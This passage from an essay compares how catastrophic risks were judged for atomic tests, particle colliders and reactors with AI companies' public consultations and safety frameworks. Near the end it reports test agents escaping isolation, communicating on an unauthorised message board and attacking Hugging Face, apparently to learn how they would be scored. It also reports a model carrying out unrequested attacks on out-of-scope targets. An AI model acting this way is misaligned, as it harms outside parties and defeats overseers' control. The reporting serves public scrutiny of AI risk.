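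Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll the same year. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers questions, discusses them in small groups with information from experts, and then answers again. More than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how chatbots should behave, including how human they should seem. Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, grade the company's forums as L1 too.

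OpenAI's "democratic inputs to AI" programme paid ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways of consulting the public about the rules AI should follow. The company said at the start that it did not intend the experiments to bind its decisions. The programme was therefore L1 at most, and fell far short of the elected governance board Altman described in 2016.

Governments have also held panels on AI. In 2024, 60 randomly chosen people in Belgium spent three weekends discussing what the European Union should do about AI. They had more time than most participants in the company exercises, but they too could only advise.

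The table applies the same scale to the earlier cases, which Ovadya and colleagues don't grade.

| Case | Who took part | Question | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cambridge, 1976–77** | A board of residents | Does P3 research endanger public health in the city? | L1, though the council adopted nearly everything |
| **Austria, 1978** | About 3.2 million voters | Should the law opening Zwentendorf take effect? | L3 |
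| **Sweden, 1980** | About 4.8 million voters | How should Sweden phase out nuclear power? | L1 |
| **Anthropic, 2023** | About 1,000 Americans | What principles should a chatbot follow? | L1, arguably |
| **Meta, 2023** | Over 1,500 people in four countries | How should chatbots behave? | L1 |
| **OpenAI, 2023** | Ten teams and their participants | How can the public help write rules for AI? | L1 at most |
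| **Belgium, 2024** | 60 residents | What should Europe do about AI? | L1 |

A process's level is a poor guide to its influence. Cambridge's board and Anthropic's exercise were both L1, but the board's advice became law within weeks, while Anthropic put a single clause into a released product. The level also doesn't measure quality, which Ovadya and colleagues assess separately by asking, for instance, whether participants represent the population and have the information they need. They warn that making a badly designed process binding could commit everyone to a poor decision.

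The organisers of these AI exercises never asked participants what chance of catastrophe they would accept, or whether anyone should build superintelligence. The newsletter Obsolete's main objection to company consultations is that companies ask people how they would adjust the technology, whereas a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build it. Obsolete also claims that no public would vote to build AI that replaces its labour. No country has held such a vote, so this is only a guess, but the main objection doesn't depend on it.

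Two researchers at McGill University, writing in Stuff, use the term "participation-washing" for exercises that appear to give the public a say but give it no power. They say that organisers typically bring the public in late, ask narrow questions and keep control of the outcome. This description is fair if the company exercises are judged as a way of deciding on existential risk, but perhaps harsh given what they set out to do. A company can learn something useful by asking a thousand people whether its chatbot should give medical advice, even if it isn't bound by their answer.

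Ovadya and colleagues think the case for deciding democratically is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the effort. One of their examples is setting the safety thresholds a model must meet before release, though they don't say which decisions must be democratic. Decisions about existential risk meet these conditions better than almost any others a company makes, but AI companies have mostly consulted people about how chatbots talk.

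A company could change this by promising to have a randomly chosen panel study the evidence whenever a model reaches a capability threshold, and to release the model only if the panel agrees. This would be L4. The promise would be hard to keep in force when a release is worth billions of dollars, because a company that can write such a rule can usually repeal it. A law would be more reliable and could also stop the company from choosing the question or the panel's advisers.

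### AI in the 2026 midterms

Candidates and campaigners made AI an issue in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, and the industry funded much of the debate. The network Leading the Future, whose donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts spending at more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites an independent tracker that found $79 million in spending across 68 congressional seats.

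When NDTV Profit reported, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had been elected, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But Leading the Future spent much of its money on safe seats, so its record is poor evidence that voters preferred light regulation.

The most expensive contest was the June congressional primary in New York involving Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so we can't infer from the result whether voters wanted less of it. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, won seats in November with Public First's help.

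In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) notes that Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024, but it also describes a strong national swing to the Democrats, which may explain much of the result. Democrats who attacked data centres also won the governorship of Texas and a Senate seat in Ohio.

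Estimates of how much AI affected people's votes depend on how pollsters asked. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (Engadget, *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*). The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The two results are compatible, because a voter can call AI a major factor and still care more about something else. The winners may therefore have little mandate from voters on AI.

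Local ballot measures had clearer results. Voters sided against development in 40 of the 41 data centre contests counted in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposal for extra reviews of large developments. In Trenton, Ohio, 80% voted to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

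These votes were mostly about electricity bills, water, noise and land rather than catastrophe. Voters had fairly good reason to think they understood these issues, since they pay the bills and would live next to the buildings. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the same people would handle a question about extinction. The votes do show that large majorities will turn down investment when they think others get most of the benefit.

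The ballot measures on data centers will probably slow AI development very little. According to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), many apply only to large projects or for a limited period, such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. A company that can't build in Trenton can build elsewhere, much as a Harvard biologist could have moved to another city in 1977.

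Voters had more control over the question than in any of the AI consultations. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). An opposition group it cites claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is roughly right, money influenced these votes less than one might expect, perhaps because residents already had firm opinions about what they wanted near their homes.

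Some measures also give voters control over later decisions. Several require officials to get public approval before a project can go ahead, which resembles L4 because a proposal automatically leads to a vote. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

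Campaigners in Ohio are collecting signatures for a statewide vote on banning large data centres. The United States has no national referendum, so Americans who want to vote on superintelligence would also have to start in the states. About half of the states let citizens put a proposal on the ballot.

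## Catastrophic risks judged by scientists, officials and courts

Few decisions about catastrophic risk are put to a public vote, though Austrians and Swedes have voted on nuclear power. Physicists concluded in wartime secrecy that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Laboratories later concluded that their particle colliders would not destroy the Earth, and American officials decided how much danger a nuclear power station may add for people living nearby. The risks in all these cases were far lower than those some leaders of AI companies have estimated for their own technology.

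### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945, American scientists set off the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test codenamed Trinity. Three years earlier, some of them had wondered whether such an explosion might end all life on Earth. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that about eight physicists were working at Berkeley in 1942 when Edward Teller asked what the bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can turn into oxygen and carbon and release energy. If the bomb made this reaction self-sustaining, fire would spread around the world. Hydrogen in the oceans raised a similar fear.

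Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, was alarmed enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile worked through the problem and found ignition extremely unlikely. By his account, Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed.

Teller later produced a fuller calculation with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin. A reaction in the air can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. The energy would come from colliding nitrogen nuclei, and most of the loss would be radiation from electrons, which escapes easily because air is transparent. When unsure, the physicists assumed the worst, such as that nitrogen nuclei react every time they touch. They still found that losses exceeded gains at any temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain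 of nuclear reactions is likely to be started".

Häggström points out that the three physicists' report ends by calling further work "highly desirable", and argues that the people in charge went ahead without knowing that ignition was impossible. He compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model probably could not yet replicate itself and gather resources, but called for more research. However, the physicists wrote their report in 1946, a year after the test, which weakens the comparison. Bethe maintained that the question had been settled before then.

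Before the Trinity test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one of the Manhattan Project's overseers, recalled in an eyewitness account held at the National Security Archive that the flash lasted so much longer than he expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

### Compton's limit

The best-known number from this episode comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the chance was calculated to be slightly lower. The world had about 2.3 billion people at the time of the project, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

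There are good reasons to doubt the story. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, who had never seen the calculations. When a radiation physicist revived the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". The figure has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a limit nine times stricter.

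The physics makes the story even less plausible, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared energy gained with energy lost, which doesn't produce a probability. To get one, somebody would have had to guess how likely the calculation was to be wrong, and there is no record here of anyone doing so. Compton's other remark, that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, is better attested. It suggests a very low tolerance for risk but doesn't give a figure.

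### Who knew and who was asked

A few physicists and their superiors judged the danger that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and nobody asked Congress or the public. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits them with taking Teller's worry seriously, since another team might have dismissed it. But secrecy ruled out any outside review, and scientists who wanted their country to have the bomb had a motive to find it safe. Ord doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, should have decided for everyone whether the checking had been thorough enough. He suggests that the project could at least have had one team argue against proceeding and another repeat the analysis independently.

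The physicists came closer to democracy among themselves. In March 1939, Leo Szilard, Teller and Fermi met to decide whether to publish their findings on nuclear chain reactions. Fermi wanted to publish, but gave way because the other two were opposed. They could agree to a majority vote because all three knew the secret.

Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that the German physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a nuclear chain reaction would stay under control. Hitler sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire. If Teller's fear had been justified, a German test would have endangered everyone, however cautious the Americans were.

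The public got an explanation only after the war. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) wrote that a bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even in a star, hydrogen takes billions of years to burn. A star also stays hot because its radiation escapes slowly, whereas a small pocket of hot water would cool almost at once. Senators could question Bethe only after the test had taken place. He told their committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", *Time* reported, a more cautious phrase than the one he used in 1975.

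Secrecy also kept the public out of the much larger decision to use the bomb. The Nation (2025) describes a contemporary objection that secrecy had denied people any chance to deliberate on something irrevocable. The ignition question was so technical that public debate might not have improved the answer, but that doesn't excuse excluding the public from the decision to drop the bomb on a city.

### Safety reviews for particle colliders

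Physicists faced a similar question in 1999, this time in public. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together, and newspapers reported fears that it might destroy the planet. One fear concerned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert any ordinary matter they touched. Another was that a collision might create a black hole, and a third was that it might change empty space into a different state that would spread at nearly the speed of light.

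Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, to review the dangers. They argued on theoretical grounds that dangerous strangelets were very unlikely. They also noted that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years, and that some of these collisions resemble those in the collider. If such collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably be gone. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, then at the European laboratory CERN, considered collisions in space. Strangelets from these would fall into stars and blow them up, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers see limits how often this can happen. Their main bound on the probability of catastrophe was about 2 in 100 million.

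In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected to treating that bound as reassuring. With six billion people alive, a probability of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and no laboratory would get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 120 bystanders. Kent calculated that the published bound was millions of times too high to be consistent with ordinary policy on radiation hazards, which would require a risk of no more than about 10<sup>−15</sup> a year even if future generations were given no value.

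Kent's figure of 120 deaths on average was a ceiling, and the theoretical arguments gave reason to think that the true risk was far lower. He objected that physicists had treated a small-looking number as acceptable without asking what it meant in lives or comparing it with the limits other industries must meet. Busza and his colleagues said in their published version that they were not trying to decide what upper limit would be acceptable. That was a proper limit on their role, but Brookhaven didn't ask anyone else to decide it either, and RHIC began operating in 2000.

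CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, prompted another round of reviews before it started in 2008. One argument for its safety was that cosmic rays had already produced collisions of comparable energy on Earth many thousands of times. Critics replied that the products of a cosmic-ray collision fly off at great speed, so a tiny black hole might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. Such stars have survived for very long periods, so either the black holes don't form or they do no harm on any relevant timescale.

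The collider reviews were much better than the wartime one because outsiders could read them and find faults, but they were not fully independent. Busza led one of RHIC's experiments, and CERN employed most of the physicists who wrote its 2008 review. CERN's member governments had approved and paid for its collider, but no one announced a limit on the chance of destroying the planet.

### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

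In *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that a calculated risk is only as good as the argument behind it. The total probability of disaster is

P(argument sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

When a review calculates a very small probability of disaster, the chance that the review is mistaken can matter far more than the calculation. Suppose a review puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the published risk.

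Ord's example of such a mistake is the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954. The designers expected a 5-megaton explosion and assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute no energy. It contributed more than the other form, and the explosion was three times as powerful as predicted. Ord thinks we should have demanded less than a 1% chance of a major error in the wartime ignition calculation. He doubts that the scientists met this standard, since they later made a serious error in a rather similar calculation.

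I find the comparison between Castle Bravo and the ignition calculation only partly persuasive. The predicted yield for Castle Bravo was wrong by a factor of three, whereas Bethe's argument that air and water would not ignite had a margin of many powers of ten. The ignition calculation also assumed the worst about nuclear reactions, while the bomb's designers were aiming for accuracy. But the designers overlooked a whole reaction, and even a wide numerical margin may not cover that kind of mistake.

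A second, independent argument makes a safety case much stronger. If two arguments for safety each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The collider physicists had two arguments, one from theory and one from the survival of stars. These are not completely independent, because astronomers use much of the same physics to understand stars.

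### How courts handled the colliders

Several people asked judges to stop the colliders, and none succeeded. In March 2008, Walter Wagner, who had also sued over RHIC, and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the LHC until there was more evidence of its safety. They relied on an American law that requires an environmental review of major federal actions. The judge dismissed the case that September because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the machine. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It ruled that a speculative fear was not an injury that gave Wagner the right to sue, and that the American government could not have prevented the harm he feared.

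The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request to stop the Large Hadron Collider in August 2008. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted the German government to intervene at CERN. The court held that she had to explain coherently how the catastrophe would happen, and that a general distrust of established physics was not enough. It reasoned that otherwise anyone could block any research by inventing a terrible enough warning.

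That is a sensible rule for colliders, where nearly all the relevant experts considered the danger negligible. But these courts decided only who could sue, whom they could sue, and on what evidence, not how large a chance of destroying the Earth would be acceptable. The American rulings also show that, even if the danger were real, a person facing extinction along with everyone else might struggle to persuade a judge that a future harm is concrete enough, or that the defendant controls it.

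### Nuclear power and Starr's double standard

Engineers and officials working on reactor safety, by contrast, tried to say openly how much risk was acceptable. In 1969 Chauncey Starr published *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* in *Science*. He estimated the risk of death per hour from activities such as skiing, hunting, flying and using electricity, and compared it with a rough measure of their benefits. He concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them. The risk they accept also seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

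By Starr's ratio, someone who would voluntarily accept Aaronson's 2% chance of catastrophe from AI would accept only about a one in 50,000 chance if the risk were imposed on her. However, Starr's data covered ordinary deaths and don't show that the ratio holds for extinction.

A more basic weakness of his method is that he inferred what people find acceptable from what they put up with, although they may not know the risk or be able to avoid it. When Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly in 1978, respondents considered the existing risks of most activities too high.

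Starr also proposed a design target for reactors that was much stricter than his upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West quote this target as about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. Both figures were only recommendations.

### From Congress to a number

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress required reactors to provide adequate protection for public health and safety, but it didn't specify how much protection is adequate. In 1974 Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five members the president appoints and the Senate confirms. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission pressed the NRC to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be.

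The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission held workshops, published drafts for comment and tried out a provisional version before adopting its safety goals in August 1986. The main principle is that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life. The commissioners took this to mean that, for an average person living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit was one in two million a year. A second goal limited the added risk of fatal cancer among people within ten miles to 0.1% of the cancer risk from other causes.

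Nobody can directly observe a risk of one in two million, so the NRC's staff came to rely on a figure that engineers can estimate more easily, the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core, which should be no more than one in 10,000 a year. With about 100 reactors, that limit allows one such accident a century on average, though most would not kill anyone outside the plant. The goals guide the NRC's rules, but a plant that misses them doesn't automatically lose its licence.

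Courts could enforce the terms on which Congress had delegated decisions about acceptable risk to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but they did not set the acceptable level themselves. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that judges should be at their most deferential when the NRC makes predictions at the frontiers of science. In 1987 an appeals court ruled that the NRC may not consider costs when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may consider them when it requires safety measures beyond that minimum.

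Khlaaf and Myers West describe American safety thresholds as largely the result of broad democratic deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. This accurately describes the chain of authority but overstates how democratically the 0.1% limit was chosen. Voters elected the politicians who wrote the law and chose the commissioners, and anyone could comment on the drafts, but nobody held a vote on the limit itself, and the people living near a plant had no veto. Even so, they could find out what the limit was and why the NRC had chosen it, and Congress could change it, whereas in 1945 nobody outside the Manhattan Project could do either.

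### How AI compares

The table compares these levels with two estimates from people who run AI companies. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will end humanity.

| Case | Probability | Harm | What the number is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trinity, 1945** | 3 in a million | Death of everyone | A limit attributed to Compton, probably wrongly |
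| **RHIC, 1999** | 2 in 100 million | Death of everyone | An upper bound from physicists |
| **Nuclear power, 1986** | 5 in 10 million a year | Early death of an average neighbour | A regulator's goal |
| **AI, Musk** | 10–20% | End of humanity | A personal estimate |
| **AI, Amodei** | 10–25% | Something going badly wrong on the scale of civilisation | A personal estimate |

A 10% chance of extinction is about 33,000 times the limit in Buck's story and five million times the RHIC bound. Musk and Amodei's estimates of 10% don't show that they find that risk acceptable. Each may believe that others would build the technology anyway and that his own company makes the outcome safer. But a physicist who gave a 10% chance that Trinity would ignite the atmosphere surely could not have defended the test by saying that the Germans might run a worse one.

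The physics cases differ from AI because physicists could use tested laws of nuclear reactions to put a bound on the danger. Similar events had also occurred naturally in stars and on the Moon. Superintelligence has no natural precedent, and no accepted theory allows anyone to calculate the chance of losing control of it. The 10% figures might therefore be far too high or far too low. For the same reason, no developer could at present show that its work met a limit of three in a million. A government that adopted Compton's supposed standard and put the burden of proof on companies would in effect ban the technology until the science improved.

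Reactor accidents also differ from extinction caused by AI because they are mostly local and the industry can learn from them. If 2,000 people live within a mile of a plant that just meets the NRC's goal, it will cause about one early death among them every thousand years. AI that could cause extinction puts everyone on Earth at risk. The same limit of one in two million a year would then mean about 4,000 expected deaths annually, as the average of a one in two million chance of all eight billion people dying at once. A rule designed to protect individuals near a reactor is thus too weak for extinction, even though it is about 20,000 times stricter than the 1% a year implied by Hubinger's estimate.

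AI's benefits could justify a higher risk limit than those of a collider or a reactor. AI might cure diseases that nothing else can, whereas a collider produces knowledge and a reactor produces electricity that other plants could supply. AI developers may also get warnings that the Trinity physicists could not. A series of AI models may show dangerous abilities before any of them can cause a catastrophe, while the bomb would either ignite the air or not within moments. Those warnings reduce the risk only if someone has decided beforehand which ones should lead developers to stop work.

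## What AI companies have set and how far they have kept to it

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework, as they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. None of the frameworks states a probability of catastrophe that the company would accept. The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, and when a model reaches one, the company's own staff judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable.

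*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it tolerates, because thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition attached. Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers they had not already listed. Four of the five have since replaced their frameworks without adding a figure for acceptable risk.

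### What the frameworks cover

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June.

| Company | Harms covered | Figures | Who decides | Effect of competitors' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Pace of AI progress | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Can loosen or tighten the rules |
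| **Google DeepMind** | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control | None for risk | An unnamed "governance function" | Can loosen them |
| **Meta** | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Test scores and refusal rates | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | None in its thresholds |
| **OpenAI** | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | None for risk | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group | Can loosen them, with conditions |
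| **xAI** | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | None for risk | Nobody named | Not mentioned |

Anthropic and OpenAI define catastrophe differently. Anthropic uses the term only for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI includes anything that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or more, so it puts an attack that kills 5,000 people in the same class as one that kills everyone. Under the Dutch nuclear authority's rule, the permitted probability of an event falls with the square of the death toll, so the attack that kills everyone would have to be about 2.6 trillion times less likely than the one that kills 5,000.

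Meta's policy covers only outcomes that are immediate or impossible to remedy, and the company handles gradual harms under other policies. The policy therefore leaves out the slow loss of self-government that Lazar and Pascal fear, but it includes failures of the controls that let people test an AI before release and monitor it afterwards.

Meta comes closest to setting a numerical limit. In one example, it would release a model with dangerous biological knowledge only if the model refused or answered safely at least 80% of the time on a standard set of hazardous questions, and at least 40% when testers used known tricks to get round its safeguards. Meta may demand more where the danger is greater. But these percentages measure how well safeguards work, not the chance of a catastrophe.

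One of Anthropic's thresholds is AI that automates AI research, and a model can cross it by helping to double the normal rate of AI progress. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year, and use it three times as efficiently, their effective scale grows ninefold a year. At double that rate, two years of growth would fit into one, and effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Crossing the threshold triggers some of Anthropic's most demanding promises, so its exact definition matters. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define.

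xAI has moved away from numbers. In the version of December 2025, xAI (2025) said that it set out quantitative thresholds. The June 2026 version has none, although xAI promises to estimate the probability and severity of each harm and to leave a safety margin. It describes exact scenarios for losing control of AI as speculative, whereas Elon Musk, who heads the company, has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10–20%.

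Companies can also drop a danger from the list. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). The company argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the top level in the first version had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. A year later, OpenAI again included manipulation among its risk tiers, this time in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) still calls the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The law therefore seems to have led OpenAI to restore, at least on paper, a category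 that it had removed on its own authority.

### When a competitor's conduct changes the rules

Google DeepMind allows its staff to consider the abilities and safeguards of other companies' public models. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards, Google's release probably adds little to the danger.

Suppose the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1%, and the careless release of one AI model raises it to 2%. Each similar model released after that might add only a tenth of a percentage point, which is small next to the first increase, but ten of them would together add as much risk as the first did. Koessler and colleagues warned of this problem.

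OpenAI has a similar escape clause with more conditions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The announcement is useful because outsiders can at least object, but OpenAI still makes all the judgements.

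Meta instead uses as its baseline what an attacker could do without any general-purpose AI. A rival's reckless release doesn't change that baseline, so Meta can't use it to justify a reckless release of its own under these thresholds. This approach is stricter but can seem wasteful, because Meta may withhold a model whose dangerous abilities anyone can already get elsewhere.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

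In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model unless it had adequate safeguards for that model's abilities. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that promise. Anthropic now has one set of measures that it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry but says it can't commit to following alone.

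Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the careless ones determine how fast AI advances. The company that paused also loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. Anthropic admits that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It also found that listing the exact safeguards for future models was too rigid, and now prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe.

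The argument is sound if Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the outcome safer, but Anthropic itself judges whether it does. Every competitor can make the same argument about itself. If five companies would each stop only when the other four do, none of them stops, even if all five think the risk is too high.

Anthropic tries to deal with this through conditional promises. They apply once it has a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, or in the first case is about to have one:

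- **Clear lead:** If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Careful competitors:** If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can.

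Neither promise covers the case that worries people most, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Bostrom thinks current leads last only a few months, so a clear lead may be rare. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but doesn't promise to.

Critics reply that a pledge to pause matters mainly when rivals are not pausing, because a company is then most tempted to continue. The AI policy newsletter Transformer headlined its February 2026 article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the goals in Anthropic's new safety roadmap are not hard commitments either, though the company accepts that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

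Anthropic had already loosened its old pledge. In October 2024, it doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six and dropped a fixed safety buffer between a model's measured abilities and the danger level. In May 2025, it narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. The company had reasons for each change, such as giving staff time to run better tests, and it published them all in a changelog. But the pledge was never as firm as it looked, because the same people who had to meet the rules could relax them.

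The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months that assesses the danger of its models and explains why the benefits justify that danger. The company must acknowledge a significant risk even when other companies' models are just as dangerous. Readers can therefore see much more of its reasoning than before, but are less able to hold it to a fixed limit.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

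OpenAI uses two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level must have safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level must have them during development too, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. For cyberattacks, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, says this bar sounds extremely high.

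OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, as a precaution. Six months later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. The company had reached that conclusion the night before. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra the company's first Critical model. Two days later OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers, with wider access to follow.

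The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. This is a sensible way to release a model whose main danger is that criminals will use it to break into computers. Restricting access would do little against a model that was dangerous to its developer, because that danger begins before anyone outside the company can use it.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. Reuters reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that fell short of strengthened controls. The company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August and released the model less than a week later. OpenAI can fairly say that it paused, improved its safeguards and then went ahead, as the framework requires. But the whole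 process took four weeks, and OpenAI itself had written the threshold, judged the evidence and decided when the new safeguards were good enough.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, gives some reason for concern. The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, against targets outside its task. The figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3%, as The Next Web reported in September 2026. Customers shouldn't expect attacks at that rate, because the test removed one layer of protection, but the results show how much depends on the filters. The institute reported them on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release had begun.

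### What prompted the pauses

The events that led to OpenAI's first pause began when agents it was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test would score them.

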